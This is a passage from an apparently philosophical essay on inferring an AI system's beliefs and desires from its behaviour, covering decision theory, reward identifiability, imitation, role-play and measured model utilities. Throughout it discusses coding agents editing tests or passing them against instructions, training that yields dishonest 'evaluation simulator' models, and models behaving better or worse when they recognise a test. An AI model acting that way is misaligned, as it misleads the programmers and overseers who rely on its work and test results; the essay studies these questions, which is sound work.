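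Suppose the coding agent assigns a utility of 0 to leaving the test alone. It might be a believer, which has a credence of 0.8 that the test is faulty and values correcting a faulty test at 1 and spoiling a sound one at −1. An edit then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Or it might be a doubter, which has a credence of only 0.2 that the test is faulty but values correcting a faulty test at 4 and spoiling a sound one at −0.25. An edit then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.25, which is also 0.6, so both agents would edit the test. The difference would matter a great deal to the programmer, because the doubter edits tests that it thinks are probably right.

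Giving the agent new information doesn't help much to tell the believer from the doubter. If both revise their credences by Bayes' rule and treat the information as equally strong evidence, it multiplies all of the doubter's expected utilities by the same factor relative to the believer's, so the two still rank actions the same way. For example, once they are certain that the test is sound, an edit is worth −1 to the believer and −0.25 to the doubter, and neither wants to make it. They might still edit by mistake at different rates. Under the softmax rule with β at 0.8, the believer edits 31 percent of the time and the doubter 45 percent. But to use this difference, the programmer would have to know that β was the same for both, and she can learn β only from their behaviour.

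### What Ramsey and Savage assumed

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s nevertheless showed that an agent's choices, if they are consistent enough, can determine both its degrees of belief and its utilities. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are left arbitrary.

Ramsey began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. The fall of a coin will usually do. Suppose the agent prefers a pass to a fail, and is indifferent between "pass if heads, fail if tails" and "fail if heads, pass if tails". Then its credence in heads must be one half. We can now use the coin to measure values. If the agent is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. Once we have a scale of utilities, we can measure any other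 credence. If the agent would just as soon have B for certain as a gamble that pays A when some proposition is true and C when it is false, its credence in the proposition is

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

With A worth 10, B worth 4 and C worth 0, that comes to 0.4.

Savage started instead from the agent's ranking of all possible acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. If the ranking obeys his axioms, exactly one set of credences fits it, assuming each consequence is worth the same in every state. Ramsey's method needs the same assumption about its prizes, and that assumption rules out the doubter.

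The agent's choices can't confirm the assumption that a prize is worth the same to it whatever happens. Suppose we let the coding agent choose between a prize if the test is faulty and the same prize if it is sound. The believer, which thinks the test is probably faulty, bets on faulty. The doubter thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. If it valued the prize equally in both cases, it would bet on sound, and we could tell the two agents apart. But if the prize is worth 4 to the doubter when the test is faulty and 0.25 when it is sound, a bet on faulty is worth 0.8 to it and a bet on sound only 0.2, so it makes the same bet as the believer. Most of us are happy to assume that a small sum of money is worth the same whatever happens, but we shouldn't assume this about an umbrella, whose value depends on the weather.

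Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that Savage's axioms demand more rationality than most current AI systems have. Savage's theorem also requires a ranking of every possible act, but an agent's behaviour reveals only its favourite. Even if we can fit credences and utilities to a system, they may not reflect anything it has learned, since we might also be able to fit them to a system that picks its actions at random.

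### Planners and rewards

Ramsey and Savage assumed that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs and desires. Observers who are unsure of this must also work out how the agent gets from what it wants to what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this the agent's planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about an AI system trying to learn what people want, but their algebra applies equally to people trying to learn what an AI system wants.

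A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. A policy π names the action that the agent takes in each state. A planner turns reward functions into policies, so a planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if

planner(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy π and exactly how the environment works. Even then, every reward function fits π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π.

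Some of the explanations that fit are very simple. In the fully rational explanation, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each state and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the fully anti-rational explanation, the rewards are negated and the agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the indifferent explanation, the agent wants nothing, and its planner would have produced the same behaviour whatever it wanted. Under these explanations, the coding agent edited the test because it wanted to make exactly that edit, because it wanted above all not to make it, or without wanting anything.

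None of these explanations is what people mean by working out what an agent wants, but a preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any sensible planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, a short extra program can run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, and another can turn the policy into any of the silly explanations above. Each silly explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between a sensible explanation and its mirror image, in which the agent wants the exact opposite and is as bad at getting it as the sensible agent is good at getting what it wants, because a program can turn one into the other with just two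 minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the silly ones. They argue that this is because human biases are untidy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. To explain this behaviour sensibly, we have to judge how much of each price comes from bias and how much from liking chocolate, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, may judge this differently.

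The result has some loopholes. In a sufficiently odd programming language, the sensible explanation would be the shortest. A program's total length also doesn't show how the program is organised. The shortest program that plays a certain chess player's moves may well have one part that searches through positions and another that scores them. The fully rational explanation is then short only because its reward function contains this whole program. Someone who looked at the parts could reasonably object that the search inside the reward function was the planner all along. I think this is a good answer to the fully rational and indifferent explanations, but it doesn't help against the mirror image, which has the same parts with the signs reversed.

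### Rewards that the data leave open

Even if we know the planner, and the agent always chooses as well as possible, different reward functions can still fit its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sort reward functions into groups whose members would produce exactly the same data, so even infinite data of that kind can identify only the group, not which reward function in it the agent has.

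Some of the differences within a group hardly matter. We might give the coding agent a bonus for opening the test file and take the bonus away again when it closes the file. In general, we can choose any function Φ of the state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a whole history the additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state, which every plan has in common. The best plan is therefore still the best plan.

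Behaviour can also hide more alarming differences, such as whether an agent prefers a crash to a pass. Suppose an edit leads to a pass with probability 0.8 and a crash with probability 0.2. If an agent values a pass at 1 and a crash at −1, the edit is worth 0.6 to it on average. The edit is also worth 0.6 to an agent that values a pass at 0.5 and a crash at 1. We can tell the two agents apart by making a pass and a crash equally likely, since the edit is then worth 0 to the first and 0.75 to the second. We could also have the agent compare complete histories, such as an edit followed by a pass and an edit followed by a crash.

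How much the ambiguity matters depends on what we want to use the reward function for. Skalse and colleagues point out that it does no harm if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer to our question. A programmer needs to know whether the agent likes crashes if she is about to change the odds, but not if she only wants to predict what it will do tomorrow with the same tools and odds.

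### Honest answers and approved answers

Training can leave this kind of ambiguity in a system's goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider developers who want a model to tell them what it believes, including about things they can't check. In one example, the developers train a model to say whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The engineer makes no marking mistakes during training, but would miss some subtle bugs in later code.

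Friedl and colleagues define an honest model as one that gives the answer it thinks most probable. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it expects the engineer to accept. Both get full marks in training, and their answers differ only when they meet a bug that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that do equally well in training, then training may produce the simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training, every fully capable agent ends up dishonest, because it scores better by repeating those mistakes than by correcting them.

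The proofs assume that the agent chooses optimally and isn't mistaken about what it observes. They also assume that each question is only about the value of some variable, and that the agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables. Real models may think in quite different variables from their developers, but this would presumably make honesty harder to train, so we shouldn't expect to avoid the result by dropping this last assumption.

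The most important assumption is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Under this assumption, developers can't be certain of getting an honest model, which is a much weaker conclusion than the word "impossibility" suggests. The model may well turn out honest. Training may even favour honest models, for instance if it is easier to learn to report the state of the code than to learn both that and the engineer's blind spots. Nobody has shown that it does, and the theorem doesn't settle the question. Developers could also use evidence from inside the model when they give feedback, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

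Developers could plant a bug that they know about and the engineer doesn't. If the model reports the bug, it isn't simulating the engineer. But it might be simulating the developers, and we could then ask what it would say about bugs that they would miss too.

### Charity and a change of scene

People work out one another's motives every day, so something must narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. Davidson's radical interpreter relies on one such assumption, which Curry (2020) describes in *Interpretivism and norms* as a rule to choose the interpretation that makes the speaker most intelligible as a rational agent.

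This kind of charity rules out the anti-rational agent, though not the doubter, which is rational given its odd values. But a charitable interpreter also expects an agent to believe what its evidence supports. If the coding agent has read a specification that clearly contradicts the test, she will attribute to it a high credence that the test is faulty and infer its values from that. Simplicity also slightly favours the believer, because the doubter's values are the believer's with a separate correction for each state.

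The principle of charity is more useful for inferring beliefs than desires. A programmer can read the files that an agent has read to work out what it should believe, but she has no similar record of what it should want. She could look at what its training rewarded, but several goals may have earned the same rewards.

Watching an agent in varied environments helps us infer its desires. If we know what it believes about the odds, and see it choose under many different odds, we can rule out most of the strange reward functions that fit its choices under one set. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this for agents that choose optimally. But they point out that more environments need not help if we don't know how rational the agent is, because its choices there also fit the mirror-image explanation, in which it has the opposite desires and always chooses the worst option for satisfying them.

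Knowing an agent's goal may also not be enough to predict how it will behave in environments we haven't tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for as many good outcomes as possible. It knows exactly how well the treatments work in its present patients. Treatment A gives a good outcome in 40 percent of them and treatment B in 60 percent, so it prefers B. Its owners want to use it for patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. The paper gives two causal models that both fit everything observed so far. If the AI has internalised the first, it will expect B to work for 80 percent of the new patients and A for 20 percent. If it has internalised the second, it will expect A to work for 80 percent and B for 40 percent, and will switch to A.

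The record of its behaviour limits the advantage that the AI could see in B to between −40 and +80 percentage points. Without the record, the range would be −100 to +100. The narrower range still isn't enough to rule out either treatment. In general, Bellot and colleagues find that we are more likely to be able to rule out a choice when the new condition was already common in the data.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

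We can infer much more about an agent's beliefs if an experimenter sets its goal and the agent is good at reaching it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that we can recover this knowledge from its choices alone.

Their method turns each question about probability into a choice between two ways to succeed. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door, and we want to infer the probability from the agent's behaviour. We give the agent the goal of stepping left or right and then pressing the button ten times. If it steps left, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times, and if it steps right, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. With a true probability of 0.3, the door has a 38 percent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. A capable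 agent will therefore step right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. Without knowing the probability, we can raise k until the agent changes sides, then divide that value of k by ten to estimate it.

The proof requires an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities don't change. The agent has at least two actions, sees which state it is in and doesn't randomise. It also has to be competent. For goals made up of as many as n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the estimate is then off by at most

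√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a P of 0.3, goals of up to 100 steps and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about seven percentage points. It gets tighter as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals. But an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in its next step reveals nothing about the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could extract them from its policy.

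They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that randomise, as language models do. The agent's δ then has to be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between left and right would have at least half the best chance of success, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The paper also no longer requires the agent to see which state it is in. The result holds even if all the states look the same to the agent, because it needs knowledge only for its first step, when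 it bets on left or right, and can then press buttons at random for as long as it takes. But this depends on defining the goals by what really happens. If we define them by what the agent observes, it can do perfectly without knowing the underlying environment.

The doubter is not a problem here, because success counts the same in every state of the world. The experimenter has imposed this condition, which Savage had to assume. We can also check competence by counting successes, without first deciding what the agent wants.

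We recover how the environment really works, though, and an agent's beliefs about it can be false. Richens and colleagues claim to show only that this information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. They offer a variant for recovering the agent's own picture of the world, right or wrong. This variant assumes that the agent has such a picture and pursues the goal reasonably well according to it. Counting successes can't confirm that assumption, because an agent may fail either because it has a false belief or because it never took up the goal. For example, a coding agent told to follow the specification may be trying to pass the tests instead. If we assume it is trying to follow the specification, we will misread its beliefs.

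### Ignorance, or no fact of the matter

If two interpretations still fit equally well after all this, we may not know which is right, or there may be no fact about which is right.

Curry describes a parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday and professes the creed, but tells her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her priest says she believes in the resurrection, and her deacon says she doesn't. They agree about how she behaves, and even about what she thinks and feels from moment to moment. Most functionalists would say at least one of them is mistaken, because the state of her cognitive system settles what she believes. Davidson would agree that at least one is mistaken, but because only one interpretation makes the best sense of her. Dennett would ask who predicts her behaviour better. If they do equally well over the long run, he thinks there is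 no deeper fact about what she believes, though he expects such cases to be rare. Curry thinks they may be common, and that the priest and the deacon can both be right, because each has his own standard of what counts as believing.

Quine argued that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language were disposed to say and still disagree, with no fact to make one of them correct. David Lewis rejected this kind of conclusion about belief and desire. If two interpretations satisfied every constraint we had thought of, he took that as a sign that we hadn't thought of all the constraints.

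The examples in this debate differ in kind. Doubling all of an agent's utilities changes only the scale, which Davidson compares to switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We could resolve the medical AI case by letting it treat some patients who take the second drug. The believer and the doubter are the hard case because they would make the same choices in every situation. A representationalist can say that the coding agent is one or the other, depending on whether some state inside it works as a credence of 0.8 or of 0.2. Dennett would have to say that there is no fact about which it is, unless one interpretation was a more compact guide to its behaviour. On Davidson's view, it is the believer if its evidence supports a credence of 0.8.

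## Imitation and role-play as rival explanations

The believer and the doubter would make the same choices, but both have beliefs and desires. A language model might behave as it does without having either. Developers train these models to continue text that people wrote, and people constantly write about what they think and want. A model might sound as if it had beliefs and desires only because it imitates that writing.

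### How imitation weakens the evidence

Suppose a dog that wants to go out scratches at the back door half the time, and a dog that doesn't want to go out scratches one time in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is 50, so an owner who began at even odds and hears scratching should be 98 percent sure that the dog wants to go out. Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot about its weekend, and it writes that it would love to get outside. A chatbot that really wanted this might say so half the time, but a chatbot without the desire might say it 45 percent of the time, because people write such things so often. The ratio is then 1.1, which moves even odds only to 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why behaviour that is strong evidence of a desire in an animal can be very weak evidence of one in a language model.

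The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, which they raised about sentience, the capacity to feel. Scientists who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for signs such as nursing a wound. This works for crabs because they can't have learned from the research which signs scientists look for. A language model's training data include that research and many descriptions of people in pain, so the model can produce the verbal signs whether or not it feels anything, and without any plan to deceive.

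Eric Schwitzgebel's mimicry argument is about why a chatbot's writing resembles a person's. Stripes are normally a good sign that an insect can sting, but some harmless flies have evolved wasp-like stripes that keep birds away. Once we know an insect has stripes because they make it look like a wasp, we need other evidence that it can sting. Similarly, if a chatbot writes as it does because its developers trained it to resemble human writers, we can't infer from its writing alone that it has whatever lies behind such writing in people. The chatbot might still have it, just as a striped mimic might have a sting.

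Whether these arguments count against attributing belief as much as sentience depends on how easily a system could produce the behaviour without the mental state. People can describe a toothache convincingly without having one, but it is much harder to answer varied questions about a subject without keeping track of the facts. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that he was not in Rome that day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish asked where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, got married, it again answered Berdychiv. Something has to make these answers agree, and on an undemanding account of belief, a system that reliably gives consistent answers like these has the belief. ChatGPT wasn't perfectly reliable, since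 in another trial it put the wedding in Paris.

Desires are somewhere in between. An AI system can write "I want to help" as easily as it can describe a toothache. But if a coding agent imitates someone who wants a test to pass, and keeps trying new methods until it passes, the agent has done what such a person would do. On the view that desires are dispositions to act, an imitation that held up in every situation would be a desire. On Strawson's view, desire involves a disposition to feel pleasure, so the gaming problem is as serious for desire as it is for sentience.

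### When imitation competes with belief

Debunking arguments use a model's training or mechanism to explain away its apparent mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an argument works only if its explanation competes with the mental one, so that we can't accept both, and is the better explanation. Explaining in terms of nerve cells why somebody reached for a glass doesn't show that they weren't thirsty. Similarly, saying that a model "just predicts the next word" doesn't rule out that it predicts the last word of an unfamiliar syllogism by working out what follows from the premises.

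They also object that such explanations are uninformative. Training on human text can explain anything a model writes, just as the motion of matter can explain anything a person does, but neither explanation helps us predict what comes next. A hypothesis that allows every possible output assigns a low probability to each one. To compete with an explanation based on beliefs, the imitation hypothesis has to be more specific. We might suppose, for example, that a model continues a text the way people usually continue similar texts.

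This version predicts distinctive mistakes. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, chatbots still gave this answer. We would expect this if they were matching the familiar wording, but not if they had understood the new story. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. So one such mistake is weak evidence against belief. The evidence would be stronger if a model's answers reverted to the familiar version on many subjects.

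Grzankowski and colleagues accept that reports of conscious experience are different. A model's training data contain so many first-person reports of experience that we can plausibly explain why the model produces them without supposing that it experiences anything. This explanation does compete with the claim that the model is conscious.

They defend what they call modest inflationism. If a model meets the conditions of some plausible, undemanding account of belief, such as Fodor's, we may say that it has beliefs, provided we make clear that this is all we mean. They argue that this doesn't define belief so loosely that anything could have it, because Fodor's conditions describe a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. That seems reasonable, but those conditions concern what a system's inner states represent and cause, so good behaviour can only be evidence that a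 model meets them.

They also treat people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to chatbots as some evidence about what the word "belief" covers. But *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a later paper by one of the four, stresses that developers deliberately make chatbots seem human. If that design would lead people to ascribe beliefs to a chatbot whether or not it had any, their readiness to do so is weak evidence that it does.

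### Characters, props and the chat game

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. When it writes that it is afraid of being switched off, we can say that the character is afraid without saying that the network is. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. If we take the chatbot's behaviour at face value, it has chosen an object, remembers it and answers truthfully. If it is only playing the part of someone who has chosen, its answers together only need to fit at least one object.

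We can test this by saving the game just before the end and having the model reveal the object several times. If it had settled on a teapot, it should say "teapot" every time. If it was playing a part, it may name a teapot once and a kettle the next time, both consistent with its earlier answers. The result could be different for a model that writes out its reasoning. If it had written "teapot" in a hidden note at the start and could still read the note, it should give the same answer each time, and there would be a good case that it really had chosen.

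*Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises a difficulty for such views, because role-play normally requires somebody to play the role. An actor playing Hamlet has beliefs and desires of her own, including a desire to perform well. If the network has nothing comparable, calling its behaviour "role-play" gives us reason to be careful about the character's attitudes but doesn't explain what produces the performance.

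In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that the outputs of current chatbots literally mean nothing, because the programs neither intend to communicate nor follow the conventions of a language. He thinks we can still learn from chatbots, as we can from a pocket calculator, because we pretend that they are answering us. He compares their text to a prop in a play. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the banana is a dagger in the story, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended.

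Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could type to it in private. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at the theatre. If she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, we might expect her to have worried about switching it off at night.

Mallory's account therefore predicts that users will rely on a chatbot for some purposes without acting in every way as if it had a mind. He accepts that this isn't true of everyone. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious.

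We can't use Mallory's account to predict what a model will do next. A coding agent working overnight may change a test when nobody is there to imagine anything. Mallory could say that the make-believe begins when the programmer reads the agent's report the next morning, but the programmer would still want to know why the agent made the change. Mallory also allows that a network may represent things even if its words mean nothing, as a parrot's brain presumably does. So one could accept his view of chatbot speech and still think that a model has beliefs.

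Frankish grants that chatbots have beliefs, perhaps millions of them. He adopts Dennett's approach, partly to give the models the benefit of the doubt. But he thinks their only basic desire is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and must give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. On his account, when ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, it did so because it believed this was true and relevant, and so a good move in the game. It had no wish to inform anybody. Frankish calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means relating to desire).

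His main argument is that our desires come from our needs, and a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or comforting people. He also thinks we can predict the model's behaviour just as well from the desire to play the game as from a longer list of desires. He admits that if we looked only at what people say, we could interpret them as playing the chat game too, but we ascribe more desires to them because of everything else they do.

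Coding agents therefore matter because they do more than talk. A player of the chat game should want its reply to be a good move, whereas an agent that wants working software should also care about the state of the code. We could give an agent a chance to fix a serious bug that it will never have to mention. If it often fixes such bugs when nothing in its instructions calls for it, a desire for working code predicts its behaviour better than the chat game does. The agents that passed impossible tests against their instructions are also hard for Frankish to explain, since they weren't being cooperative. He could add passing tests to the rules of the game. But if the rules include whatever training happened to reward, we can't predict what an agent will do by saying that it wants to play.

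### Who would hold the attitudes

If a chatbot plays characters, we also have to decide whether any beliefs and desires belong to the network, the character or something else. Birch argues that it is an illusion that one companion is present throughout a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his example, in which a data centre in Vancouver processes one step of a conversation, another in Virginia processes the next, and a third in Texas the one after that. Only a written record continues, he says. They reply that two copies of the same model have the same dispositions, so switching between them need not interrupt anything. Birch could answer that companies sometimes send different parts of a conversation to different models.

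Keeling and Street think he is wrong about where the character exists. They think it exists in the exchange between the user and whatever produces the replies, and that it persists as long as its later states build on its earlier ones. If a user tells the assistant off for being condescending, and it apologises profusely the next time it is, the rebuke has had a lasting effect on the character, wherever the computers are.

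They test this idea against a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the game quite well by ascribing desires to the queen, but he can do at least as well by ascribing to Roberta a desire to keep the game going and some beliefs about what the queen is like. Ascribing these to Roberta also works when she does something out of character and Callum stops the game to complain. There is therefore no need to count the queen and the bard as two additional minds.

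Keeling and Street think nobody in a conversation with a chatbot corresponds to Roberta. They cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues that, outside user-assistant dialogues, trained models behave much like models that have had only pretraining, and produce output that makes no sense psychologically. That leaves the character as the best candidate for having a mind, at least for interpretationists. The character also differs from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Nothing the ball does can settle a disagreement about what Wilson thinks, but two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see who was right.

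A network might behave consistently across many characters, so it seems hasty to claim that nobody is behind the character. A programmer could ask a coding agent to be a cautious engineer in some sessions and a brash young hacker in others. If it edited tests equally often in both roles, that tendency would be better evidence about the network than about the characters. Zhong and colleagues showed that an agent's cheating depends heavily on its instructions, but changing the instructions isn't the same as changing the character it plays.

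In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based threads of memory, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. He ascribes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to these entities and draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which an operation leaves office workers with separate memories for work and home. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that he also draws a comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but which a shopper easily treats as one cart.

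Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also treat each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. On their view, objective interpretationism, these beliefs and desires are real. Goldstein suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for a single set of attitudes for the whole model.

A single conversation can contain more than one character, as when a user asks an assistant to become a pirate halfway through. We could check whether the pirate acts on what the user told the assistant earlier. If it does, the user will predict it better by treating the whole conversation as one agent whose beliefs persist, though the pirate may have new desires.

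How we divide conversations among agents affects what we can infer from their behaviour, though *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, calls the question of where the interlocutor is located a dead end. Suppose that in one conversation a coding agent prefers editing a test to rewriting the function, and rewriting the function to reporting a problem. In another, it prefers rewriting to reporting and reporting to editing. In a third, it prefers reporting to editing and editing to rewriting. If we pool the conversations, the "agent" seems to have circular preferences, because it prefers editing to rewriting, rewriting to reporting, and reporting to editing in two conversations out of three each. Yet its ranking within each conversation was consistent.

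Pooling can hide firm beliefs too. If a model answers yes to a question 95 percent of the time in half its conversations and 5 percent of the time in the other half, the pooled record makes it look undecided. We can detect this by asking twice in each conversation. If the kind of conversation is the only thing linking the two answers, they will agree about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the model were undecided everywhere. It would be better to ask indirectly the second time, as Frankish did with Sally's trip, because the model may repeat an answer it can see in the transcript.

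Treating every conversation as a new agent would also weaken the programmer's conclusion about the two edits. She put the probability of a shortcut at 0.81, assuming that the agent had the same beliefs and desires in both sessions, apart from what she told it about the test. If each session were a separate agent whose attitudes were no evidence about the others' attitudes, only the second edit would be evidence about the second agent, and the probability would be 0.65. The right probability is probably between these two figures, since the sessions share a network but not a transcript.

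### When a model takes itself to be tested

Evaluation awareness means that a model believes it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Evaluators often write short, tidy scenarios with an obvious temptation, and a model may be able to distinguish these from ordinary work. If so, its behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Suppose the programmer has told the coding agent that the test is correct, and this time it leaves the test alone. She earlier estimated that an agent looking for a shortcut would do this with probability 0.4, and an agent that wants correct code with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.4 in favour of the second. Ten such sessions would raise it to about 5,700.

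Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an agent looking for a shortcut recognises her prompt as a test, and that it then behaves exactly like the agent that wants correct code. The ratio for one session falls to 1.13. Repeating the prompt can never raise the combined ratio above 1.25, because an agent that recognises the wording as a test once will recognise it every time. On these assumptions, bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. An edit would still favour the shortcut by 3.2 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 without evaluation awareness.

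Some models might behave worse in tests than in real use. An agent given an impossible programming problem may think that it is a puzzle, that nobody will use the code, and that a trick is a fair way to win. It might then cheat in the test but tell a real customer that the problem can't be solved. The programmer needs to know whether the agent can recognise a test and whether it then behaves better or worse.

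A researcher could make evaluations look like real work, for example by using files and requests from past projects. She could also compare the agent's behaviour in evaluations with records of its ordinary use. If the agent refrains from cheating only when it is being evaluated, something in its input must be affecting its behaviour, but this need not be a belief about evaluators. In human writing, people who face an obvious moral test often do the right thing, and the model may be continuing that pattern. To separate these explanations, she could keep the exam-like wording and vary what the prompt says about who will see the result and what will happen if the agent cheats. An agent that is avoiding the consequences should respond to these changes, while one that is only matching the style of an exam should behave much as before.

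## Testing for desires through choices

A chatbot can write that it loves poetry just because people often write such things. Its choices might be better evidence of what it wants, particularly if they are consistent across hundreds of questions, or if the model has to carry out what it picks. Researchers now have a lot of data on what models choose, but they disagree about whether anything like a desire explains those choices.

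### From choices to a utility scale

Suppose a programmer offers the coding agent two jobs at a time from a list of three: fixing a bug, writing documentation, and sorting names alphabetically. She runs a hundred trials for each pair. The agent chooses writing documentation over sorting names 69 times, and fixing the bug over writing documentation 84 times.

To put the jobs on a scale, she can assume that the agent's utility for each job varies a little from trial to trial, and that it picks whichever job is ahead at that moment. This is a random utility model. In the Thurstonian version, each utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

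P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Like the softmax rule, it makes close choices unpredictable and lopsided ones nearly certain.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so she can put sorting at 0 and give each job a variance of one half, which makes the square root 1. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, documentation has a utility of 0.5 and the bug has a utility of 1.5. She can then test the scale on the remaining pair, where it predicts that the agent will choose the bug over sorting with probability Φ(1.5), or 0.93. If the agent chose sorting over the bug most of the time, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could fit them.

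A scale like this measures how reliably an agent chooses one thing over another, which may differ from how much it cares. Most people would take six pounds over five every time, but they wouldn't much mind getting the five. To find out how much they mind, we need to offer them gambles, as in Ramsey's method.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstonian scales to 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. In each prompt they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program that concentrated on pairs that looked close in preference and included outcomes it had seldom compared. In most experiments they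 gave the model each prompt ten times, and they always presented the two outcomes in both orders.

If a model chose at random between the two outcomes in each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

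They then had models compare outcomes with gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes, as it should if the scale measures how much the model cares about each outcome. This pattern held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

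Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. They built 20 small scenarios in which one state tends to lead to another, as working hard tends to lead to promotion. Larger models valued the first state roughly in line with the value of its likely outcomes. The pattern disappeared when the scenario had unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This seems to me the best evidence in the paper, because it connects what the models choose with what they apparently believe.

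Each of these answers was a single letter, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

The most widely discussed results are about the value of lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

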